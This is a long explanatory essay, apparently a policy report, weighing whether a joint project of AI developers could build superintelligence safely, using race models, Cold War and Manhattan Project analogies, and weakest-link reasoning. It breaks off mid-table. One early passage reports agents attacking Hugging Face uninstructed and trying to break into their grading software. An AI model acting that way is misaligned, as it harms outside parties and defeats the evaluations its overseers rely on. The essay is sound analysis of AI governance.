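# Could a coalition of imperfect developers safely build a superintelligence?

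## What a joint project is and what it should be compared with

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a collection of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying to, and some people propose that these companies, or their governments, build it together instead of competing. A joint project is a single development effort that several companies or governments control together. Many of the proposals aim first for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do, and treat superintelligence as the next step. Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also requires that the system work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

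Training an AI model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Either stolen weights or a misaligned model can be enough to make a project fail.

The people who expect superintelligence soonest are often the most afraid of it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also asked the industry to slow down. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building the next AI systems, and he fears that this loop could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. His other reason was an incident in July 2026, when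 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to and tried to break into the software that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm. Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, likened the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's leaders wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. A developer who shares these fears, and who also believes that a less careful rival will go ahead regardless, has an obvious reason to consider pooling its work with others.

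### Merger, consortium and pact

Calls for "cooperation" on superintelligence refer to arrangements that have little in common. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask who holds the weights of the most capable model and who decides to start the next training run.

In a merger, one body does both. The members give up their own work at the frontier (the current limit of AI capability) and share control of a common effort. "Joint project" here means a merger. Forethought's 2026 proposal is an example. Its member states would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build the AI. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites.

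Members of a consortium pool some of their work and do the rest separately. They might share testing, security or safety research, or split the cost of a large base model that each then adapts and sells. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions a similar arrangement, in which a central project lets many companies fine-tune its models and compete to sell access. A consortium's effect on safety depends on what its members share. If they share only testing, they still race each other to build better models. Sharing a base model removes much of that race, but it may also give every member a copy of the weights. Not every project called a consortium fits this description. Intelsat originally had the word in its name, but its members jointly owned a single satellite system, so it belongs with the mergers.

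Under a pact, the projects stay separate but accept common limits. The plans that Amodei and OpenAI published in 2026 are both pacts, and neither gives a company any share of control over its rivals' models. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. He then wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek similar terms with authoritarian ones. OpenAI wants developers to keep competing, commercially and nationally, while agreeing on capability thresholds that no developer crosses without showing adequate safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traced OpenAI's plan to an essay published eight days earlier, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for shared measures of progress.

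A pact has its own difficulties. It depends entirely on verification, which means each party must be able to check that the others are keeping their word. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts have nuclear arms control in mind as a template. Companies may also need permission even to discuss a pact. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, noted that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver just so that competing companies could discuss joint limits. A pact that worked would not be evidence that a merger would work, even though arguments for one are often used to support the other.

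### Safer than what?

Forethought wrote in 2026 that the desirability of an international project "depends on what the realistic alternatives are". The same is true of its safety. A joint project can be much safer than a headlong race to build superintelligence but more dangerous than not building it.

| Alternative to the joint project | What a joint project improves | What it makes worse | The claim that the joint project is less safe |
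|---|---|---|---|
| Rival projects: several developers, each trying to finish first | Members stop racing one another and gain time for safety work | Slower decisions, more power in one place, outsiders who may speed up | Weak if the race is fierce; stronger if rules already restrain it |
| Single project: one company or government builds alone, and a ban keeps everyone else out | Partners can check one another and limit any one party's power | More parties to each decision, more people with access to secrets | Strong, unless the partners' checks prevent serious mistakes or abuses |
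| Nobody builds yet | The benefits arrive sooner | The dangers of building arrive too | Strongest, if nobody yet knows how to build safely |

The case for a joint project is strongest when the alternative is rival projects. Rivals have a reason to trade safety for speed, while a project without competitors can wait. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at the right moment could be hugely valuable, though its 2024 note is more doubtful about the size of the gain. Teams inside one project may race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between rivals without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to expose each other's faults and publish safety research, and a merged western project might provoke China into speeding up. On balance, Forethought guessed, with great uncertainty, that one western project would be worse than several, mainly because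 it would concentrate power. The comparison depends heavily on whether the separate projects are racing without rules or keeping to an agreement.

The comparison changes if one developer builds alone while a ban holds everyone else back, because the merger then has no race to end. Two of the disadvantages Forethought lists remain. More bureaucracy could lead to incompetent handling of the AI itself, and more actors could make secrets harder to keep. Forethought also counts a larger lead over competitors in favour of an international project, but an effective ban leaves no competitors to lead. The merger's remaining benefits are mostly political. No single country or company ends up in sole command, and the arrangement has a better claim to legitimacy. These benefits are important if, as Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests, the first project to build AGI could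 become a de facto world government. Somebody who counts only the loss of control to AI as a safety failure will therefore tend to favour the lone developer more than somebody who also counts a dictatorship. Partners may also sometimes veto a dangerous step that a lone developer would have taken.

The ban in this comparison is a large assumption. A United States government project could shut down its domestic competitors and still face China's. In that case the alternative is a race between fewer, larger projects, and the arguments about rival projects apply again.

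A joint project should also be compared with not building superintelligence at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this comparison in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an international project would need a ban on everyone else anyway, because the collaborators wouldn't have enough time without one. Once that ban is in place, they think the project would add only danger, because nobody has the technical ability to build superintelligence safely and working together wouldn't supply it, just as a team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist can.

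Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility is a weaker objection to a ban here than it usually is, because a joint project that needs a monopoly needs nearly the same ban, and its supporters cannot easily say that such a ban is out of reach. They can reply that Forethought's plan offers countries that stay out of the race a share of the equity and cheap access to the models, while a bare prohibition includes no such rewards. The claim that stopping is undesirable rests on the benefits forgone and on the belief that safe building is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about that, continuing development will not bring the benefits either.

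### How developers are imperfect

The members of any realistic coalition would have at least four kinds of flaw. The most familiar is poor judgment, when a developer takes a risk it could have recognised or continues when something looks wrong. According to Amodei, control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

If security is weak, a spy, a criminal or a disloyal employee can take the weights. Anthropic, for example, does not consider its own defences sufficient. According to the Japanese-language Mynavi News report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company recently postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could protect the weights better and improve alignment. It says it will wait longer if the improvements fall short.

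Commercial and national motives can distort a developer's choices even when its judgment is sound. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings (OpenAI had postponed its listing beyond the end of the year), and that the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. Governments that join a project bring national motives with them.

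Missing technical knowledge differs from the other flaws because even a careful, secure developer with no interest in profit would lack a method that nobody has found. OpenAI concedes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pooling will affect these flaws differently, because a partner may restrain a member's bad motives but can supply missing knowledge only if it has that knowledge.

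### From 2014 to the disputes of 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first well-known treatment of the idea. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, he argued that projects close to the goal might all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning, and that collaboration would slow development, spread safety ideas, reduce conflict and share the gains more fairly. Agreement is easiest early on, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but at that stage few people think the project important enough to need an agreement. In the meantime, he proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. In the same summary, the policy researcher Miles Brundage said the race model was probably too simple to fit reality well, since safety and capability might support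 each other. He also warned that a secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI turns out to be long, incremental work. A software developer in the group thought that small teams who know each other well write the best software, and Bostrom's plan reminded him of large projects that run late, go over budget and deliver something full of bugs.

By 2025 and 2026, participants openly disagreed about whether to build jointly, build separately under common limits, or not build yet. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) set out safeguards for a joint project. Forethought tentatively judged an international project the most desirable feasible option, although its 2024 note had leaned towards keeping several projects and it does not currently plan to pursue this research further. Many people inside the companies now want separate projects under common limits. In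 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed a statement asking the United States government to back the development of tools for pacing AI, but not asking for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at a pact among rivals in an interview with Oreskovic (2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody should build yet, as do campaigners such as Amadori of ControlAI, who argues that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI because limits on its deployment would come too late. Anthropic staff moved partly towards this position in June 2026 with a post about a coordinated pause that rivals could verify (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

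### Questions for an assessor

Someone who has to judge a particular proposal can put these questions to it, roughly in the order in which they decide the matter.

1. What will happen if the project does not go ahead: a race, a lone developer with everyone else shut out, or a halt? And is the proposal really a merger, or a consortium or pact under another name?
2. How much danger comes from racing, and how much of it would remain because of developers who stay outside?
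3. Which of the members' flaws would the partners correct, and which would spread to the whole project?
4. Does any member know how to make a superintelligence safe, and what evidence would show it?
5. Who can stop the project, and who tells them how large the risk is? *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, which would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It also asks for plans, written in advance, for events such as a theft of the weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
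6. How would the members detect a secret project elsewhere, and how would they keep their own weights from thieves?
7. Is the agreement lawful, and what holds a member who wants to leave it?
8. Who belongs to the project, who owns what it makes, and what may it build?

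## Estimate how much danger comes from racing

The main promise of a merger is that it removes the danger rivalry causes, so its value depends largely on how big that danger is. Nobody has measured it. No race to superintelligence has finished, so the evidence consists of game theory, a few laboratory games and some analogies with weapons programmes. This evidence is more useful for showing what a claim about racing depends on than for producing a credible estimate of the danger.

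### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the usual starting point. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the other teams build nothing and cause no harm. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

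A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ = 1, this brings the weakest possible team level with the strongest possible team that takes every precaution. If µ = 10, dropping every precaution makes little difference.

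Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because its own victory would bring it s on average and a rival's would bring it s(1 − e). The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI would now be more dangerous, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The team benefits from the cut as long as s is above µ/(en), where the gain and loss are equal. At that level the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing only its own choice.

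Adding teams doesn't change how much each gains by cutting safety, but it reduces the downside, since a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about how safely it would win. In this scenario, every team understands the risk and none is reckless. Each gives up the amount of safety that best serves its own interests, and all of them end up worse off than if they had kept every precaution.

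Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The probability of disaster in each case is:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster | Probability of disaster when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
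| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

These formulas are for two or more teams. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and its risk is 0. With µ = 1, the results are:

| What the teams know | Enmity | Five teams | Two teams | One team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
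| Their own capability | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0 |

These numbers aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real µ or e, but the pattern in them is more informative. With no information, going from five hostile teams to four lowers the risk only from 0.80 to 0.75, while going from two to one lowers it from 0.50 to 0. A merger that leaves out even one serious rival therefore misses the largest reduction in risk. Two teams with moderate enmity and no information are already as safe as one team, without merging. Armstrong and colleagues treated merging as one of several ways to reduce enmity, alongside building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

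### Why knowing more can make the race worse

In most rows of the table, risk goes up when teams learn something. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win without cutting safety, so it cuts safety. With two teams and e = 1, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of only x/2 (up to the maximum of 1). A team that doesn't know whether it is weak can't tell whether cutting safety would help it win or spoil a victory it would have had anyway.

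When everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up holds back only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is Δ/e. A leader with a margin of at least e can therefore take every precaution, but two teams that know they are level will both take none.

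Information can change the risk a lot. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 0 if no team knows any team's capability, 0.33 if each team knows only its own, and 0.42 if all capabilities are public. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as it is in the table at e = 0.5.

This finding may not count against plans such as Pachocki's, which would give developers shared measures of progress, because Armstrong and colleagues left agreements out of their model. Their teams choose once and can't promise each other anything, so they can use information only to judge when cutting corners is to their advantage. Developers trying to keep to a common speed limit need to see what the others are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a race model, cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a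 joint slowdown. Publishing progress may therefore be necessary when rivals have an agreement, even though it may be dangerous when they don't.

Extra teams can also make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a great deal, only the weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. At e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. This is a poor argument against merging, though, because the risk by then is only about 5% with either number of teams.

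### What makes the merged team safe

The zero risk for a single team rests on two assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues treated the merged team as a single decision-maker, so its members can't quarrel or race each other inside the project, and they assumed that full precautions always work. If full precautions failed one time in ten, the teams would choose the same s as before, but the risk at µ = 1 and e = 1 with no information would be 0.10 for one team, 0.55 for two and 0.82 for five. Merging would still help a lot. If full precautions failed nine times in ten, merging two teams would reduce the risk only from 0.95 to 0.90, and not building would be the obvious choice.

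A project also probably won't become more careful as soon as its rival is gone. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the United States government to delay so that his colleagues could do more calculations and tests. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, pressed on partly because of the fear of a German bomb. But it kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, according to an account by Daniel Ellsberg cited in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

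The 2013 model understates the case for merging in one respect. It assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real developers can cause one before anybody has won or after somebody else has. Suppose that five projects each carry an independent 10% risk of a disaster that would hit everybody. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster. A single project with a 10% risk is far safer, even if none of the five was cutting corners. A merged project could be four times as dangerous as each of its members was and still be about as safe as the five separate projects together.

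The weak point is the assumption that the projects' risks are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed method, they would tend to fail together, and the total risk might be little more than 10%. Merging them would then barely reduce it. Before accepting that fewer projects mean fewer chances of disaster, an assessor should ask how different the projects are and whether the members would actually close their own.

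Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, as with any public good, so it takes fewer. For two hostile teams with no information and µ = 1, their formula gives a risk of 0.50 when only the winner's precautions count and 0.75 when both sides' count equally. So a race in which everyone runs dangerous tests is worse than one with a single dangerous moment at the end, and joint control is more valuable.

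### Luck, waiting and frustrated laggards

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory nearly certain. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. States keep their precautions in indecisive races, where the same cut helps little. Decisiveness also changes how information affects risk. In one of their simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge in very decisive races and safer in the rest.

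The atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb required. Secrecy and spending grew, and in 1944 the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of the United States' GDP. If AI follows the same path, racing will be most dangerous near the end, when developers think they know exactly what it takes to win.

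Emery-Xu and colleagues also compared their results about information with events from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the Americans would give up, but they had no proof of how far behind they were and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, the first satellite, set off the space race because everyone could see it and the Americans were close behind. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no race. These cases fit the model well, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and none of them shows how much safety anyone gave up for speed.

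The early model also lacks the option to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two rivals gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy what they have or wait until they understand it better. Higher enmity never lowers the risk, and if enmity is low enough, both can wait until the technology is safe, which brings the risk to zero without any merger.

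Stafford and colleagues found that, if enmity is high, a race is most dangerous when the laggard is moderately far behind and can win only by deploying a system it doesn't understand. A laggard that is very far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can compete with a system it understands fairly well. When the laggard is in between, the leader may also take more risks, so as to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. They found a similar pattern with more than two racers.

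They also found that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both rivals always deploy the most advanced version they can build if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and the two use only a tamer version if they draw level. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy, which would raise the total risk. If a consortium shares safety research while its members keep competing, partial progress on safety could make every member confident enough to deploy something that is still dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back such results until they reduce the risk substantially. The problem disappears once the technology is safe enough, and it is smaller where enmity is so high that the rivals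 would deploy anyway.

Laboratory games give some support to the idea that developers who fall behind become more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. It is unclear how far this applies to the people who run AI companies, because the rules of such games create much of the temptation. In the two-company game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company earns 2.4 points in a round for being unsafe while its rival is safe, against 1.0 if both are safe. Being unsafe earns more in every round whatever the rival does, and the only downside is a growing risk of a setback that affects that company alone. A disaster that everyone shared might make players more careful, or less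 careful because they would bear only part of the harm.

### How much danger keeps rivals apart from the edge

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the common claim that developers will slow down by themselves when things get frightening enough. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond the threshold. If the underlying hazard is high enough, racing is not an equilibrium, because each firm would rather pause than die. If the hazard is low, the firms race, and no equilibrium sustains a permanent joint slowdown between firms that start level. Racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development.

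On this account, outside help is most valuable when the danger is real but not large enough to frighten the racers. A merger and a well-understood danger can also partly substitute for each other. Developers might stop without sharing control of anything if they came to believe that the next step would probably kill everyone, but every one of them would have to believe it in time.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into three parts: competition for the prize, the harm that each racer imposes on others, and discounting, or preferring benefits sooner. A merger would end the competition between its members and make them bear more of the harm they cause, but it wouldn't make them patient. A board that badly wants cures or revenue has a reason to hurry even without competitors. The paper also reports more direct support for merging from Bueno de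 Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

Most of these models share a limitation that could matter a great deal to a coalition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, has two identical players who learn about safety at a rate fixed in advance. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that merging would speed up learning by pooling researchers, or slow it down by creating a large project. The paper lists the fixed learning rate and the absence of private companies and smaller states among its limitations.

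### Competition can also raise safety

In every model so far, a precaution slows a team down and brings no benefit until the end of the race. But real companies sometimes gain from being safe. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson call this a race to the top in a 2024 Forethought note. For example, a company may build a safer system because customers want one.

The note adds that this incentive works only if customers can tell the difference. A business that buys an AI agent will notice if it deletes files or invents invoices, and can switch to a competitor. But it can't tell that one model has a 2% chance of escaping its developer's control and another has a 4% chance. Competition for customers therefore probably does most to reduce faults that appear early and often, and least to prevent the rare disaster that the race models are about. Some precautions serve both purposes, because an agent that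 reliably stays within its instructions is both safer and a better product.

A merger would lose some of this. It would also lose competitors' scrutiny of each other's models, which outside researchers may lack the skills or access to replace. Hadshar and Davidson did not claim to know whether the race to the top outweighs the race to the bottom. They expected only modest benefits from merging because they thought regulating several western developers was "pretty feasible". They acknowledged that they could be wrong about this, since good regulation is hard in a field this new. Readers who think governments will regulate badly, or not at all, have reason to put more weight on merging than Hadshar and Davidson did.

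### The rivals left outside

A merger of American or western companies would leave China's developers racing against it. Hadshar and Davidson argue that the merger could still reduce racing by increasing the lead. If the companies pooled their computing power, they might move faster at first and get further ahead, and a project with a long lead has time to stop later, when stopping is most useful. In the 2013 model, a larger lead also reduces the danger. With public information and e = 1, a leader whose margin is 0.25 runs a 75% risk of disaster. If pooling doubles the margin, the risk falls to 50%, and a margin of 1 brings it to zero.

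However, China could respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, and the American lead would then stay the same or shrink. The note also suggests that China could try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal the weights. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow the merged American project. If its founders had promoted it to the public as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to announce a pause, however far ahead they were. Hadshar and Davidson guessed that racing between the two countries would probably intensify. They would change their minds if China turned out to lack the computing power to compete, or if the American merger went unusually smoothly.

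A rough calculation shows how much depends on this reaction. If five teams have an enmity of 0.5, µ = 1 and no information, the risk is 0.60. Suppose four of them merge, and this alarms the fifth so much that the enmity between the two remaining projects rises to 1. The risk falls to 0.50, but it would have fallen to 0 if enmity had stayed at 0.5. If everyone's capability is public, the risk is 0.67 both before and after the merger, because the extra hostility cancels the benefit of having fewer teams. Had enmity stayed at 0.5, the risk would have fallen to 0.42.

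A bigger lead can increase the danger if a laggard can deploy an inferior system early and has some chance of winning with it, as Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard can. A merger that takes the leader from slightly ahead to well ahead could then push the laggard into a gamble. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead is always better because a team with a lower score never gets to deploy. With a frustrated laggard, only a lead so large that the laggard gives up would be safe, and no coalition can be sure in advance that it will get one. Offering the laggard something may work better. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a bargain can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it.

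A coalition can also race against a rival that isn't close to succeeding. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Before accepting that a merger must hurry because of China, an assessor should ask what evidence there is that a Chinese project is close enough to require hurrying, and who benefits from believing it is.

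### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a western project often say that superintelligence will give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, so democracies must build it before authoritarian states do. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give such an advantage, and tries to show that this is a reason not to race.

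If superintelligence would leave every other state at the winner's mercy, then China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The Americans could avoid this if their rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. They could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard when it needs huge data centres. Or the rivals might not attack because they expected to win, in which case the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. If spying works, the rivals keep up by stealing the research, and if it doesn't, they have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on this argument, adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

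The same premise implies that developers are more likely to lose control of AI. For the winner's advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve so quickly that nobody else could catch up. That speed would leave developers the least time to work out how to control each new system, and methods that worked on the last one may fail on the next. The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

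They also gave an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a disaster, which is an enmity of 1. Building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance, so it builds. If an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

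Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their example gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone should get 2 and the one that holds back alone should get 0, although their printed table swaps these two numbers, contradicting their explanation. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 9 points, it would need to be more than 50% sure. Verification can therefore be far from perfect when racing alone is worth 2 points, but has to be considerably better when it is worth 9.

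*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The conclusion depends on the payoffs, though. Katzke and Futerman chose theirs to represent leaders who believe that winning is nearly as dangerous as losing. A government confident that it could control the AI and survive any attack might value racing alone at 11 points. It would then race even if it trusted its rival completely.

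## Work out how the members' flaws combine

Developers that couldn't build a superintelligence alone might manage it together. They can pool their computing power and their researchers' time, and once one member solves a technical problem, the others can use the answer. Suppose the work consists of twenty problems and each developer has a 60% chance of solving each one. A lone developer would solve all twenty about once in 27,000 attempts. Three developers who all tried every problem and shared their answers would succeed 27% of the time, and five would succeed 81% of the time.

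The calculation assumes that a problem which defeats one developer is no more likely than any other to defeat the rest. It also assumes that merging doesn't make the developers less effective, which many people doubt. Large joint projects have a reputation for being slow and badly run, and critics often cite ITER, the late and expensive international fusion reactor. Progress in AI depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to find the bug in a failed training run. An organisation that makes these decisions badly could achieve less than a better one with a tenth of its budget. When several companies compete, the best-run one determines how fast the leading edge advances, whereas a single project has whatever management its members can agree on, which is probably closer to the average.

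The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the matter, because no company in the 1940s had a commercial reason to build an atomic bomb, whereas investors already spend enormous sums on frontier AI. It is also unclear how the first AGI will work, which makes it more useful to have several teams trying different approaches.

Slowness may not matter much if a ban holds everyone else back. Bad management would still matter, because an organisation that loses track of its experiments can also lose track of its warnings. The members could limit the damage by having one small team write the software in one place, while teams from the other members study it and look for faults. Despite these problems, there is still a reasonably good case that pooling would make the members more capable. Safety is harder to pool, because much of it depends on the worst member rather than the best.

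### Which tasks depend on the worst member

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian used a distinction that Jack Hirshleifer introduced in 1983. Suppose people are building walls to defend a city. In a total-effort task, everyone works on one wall, and its strength depends on their combined work. In a weakest-link task, each person builds one stretch of the wall, and the enemy attacks at the lowest point. In a best-shot task, each person builds a whole wall, and only the highest one matters.

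In Varian's model, each member has a value v for success and a cost c for each unit of effort. The combined effort F is the sum of the members' efforts in a total-effort task, the smallest of them in a weakest-link task and the largest in a best-shot task. The system works with probability P(F), and each extra unit of combined effort raises this probability by less than the one before. A member whose effort raises F keeps adding effort until vP′(F) = c, where P′(F) is the rate at which the probability rises with F. The level of F at which a member stops therefore depends on v/c, its ratio of benefit to cost.

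For example, suppose P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). A member with a ratio of r then wants the chance of success to reach 1 − 1/r and won't put in effort to raise it further. Three members with ratios of 100, 10 and 2 would stop at 99%, 90% and 50%. In a total-effort or best-shot task, the most committed member brings the chance of success to 99%, and the others do nothing because that is already higher than the levels they would work to reach. In a weakest-link task, no member gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so they all settle for 50%. They could do worse, because if each expects the others to be careless, none has a reason to be careful.

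The three would be much better off as a group if they took more care. If they all face the same cost per unit of effort, the level of care that maximises their total benefit gives a 97% chance of success. But that much care would cost the least committed member more than success is worth to it, so the others would have to pay or compel that member to take it.

If the members differ in how hard they find it to be careful, adding more of them helps with tasks that depend on total effort but hurts with tasks that depend on the weakest link. A larger group is more likely to include both somebody who finds care very easy and somebody who finds it very hard. Varian found that if the members are identical, adding more makes no difference to a weakest-link task. So when a coalition considers a new member, the newcomer's average quality matters less than whether it would be the most careless member.

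Chance alone makes larger groups riskier, even when every member is equally careful. If ten members each have a 95% chance of avoiding a fatal lapse, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all ten avoid one is about 60%. For the group to have a 95% chance, each member would have to cut its risk from 5% to about 0.5%. As with rival projects, the overall risk would be lower if the members tended to lapse together.

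An AI project involves all of these kinds of work:

| Work | Kind of task | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering computing power, running routine tests | Total-effort | More work gets done, unless the newcomers leave it to others |
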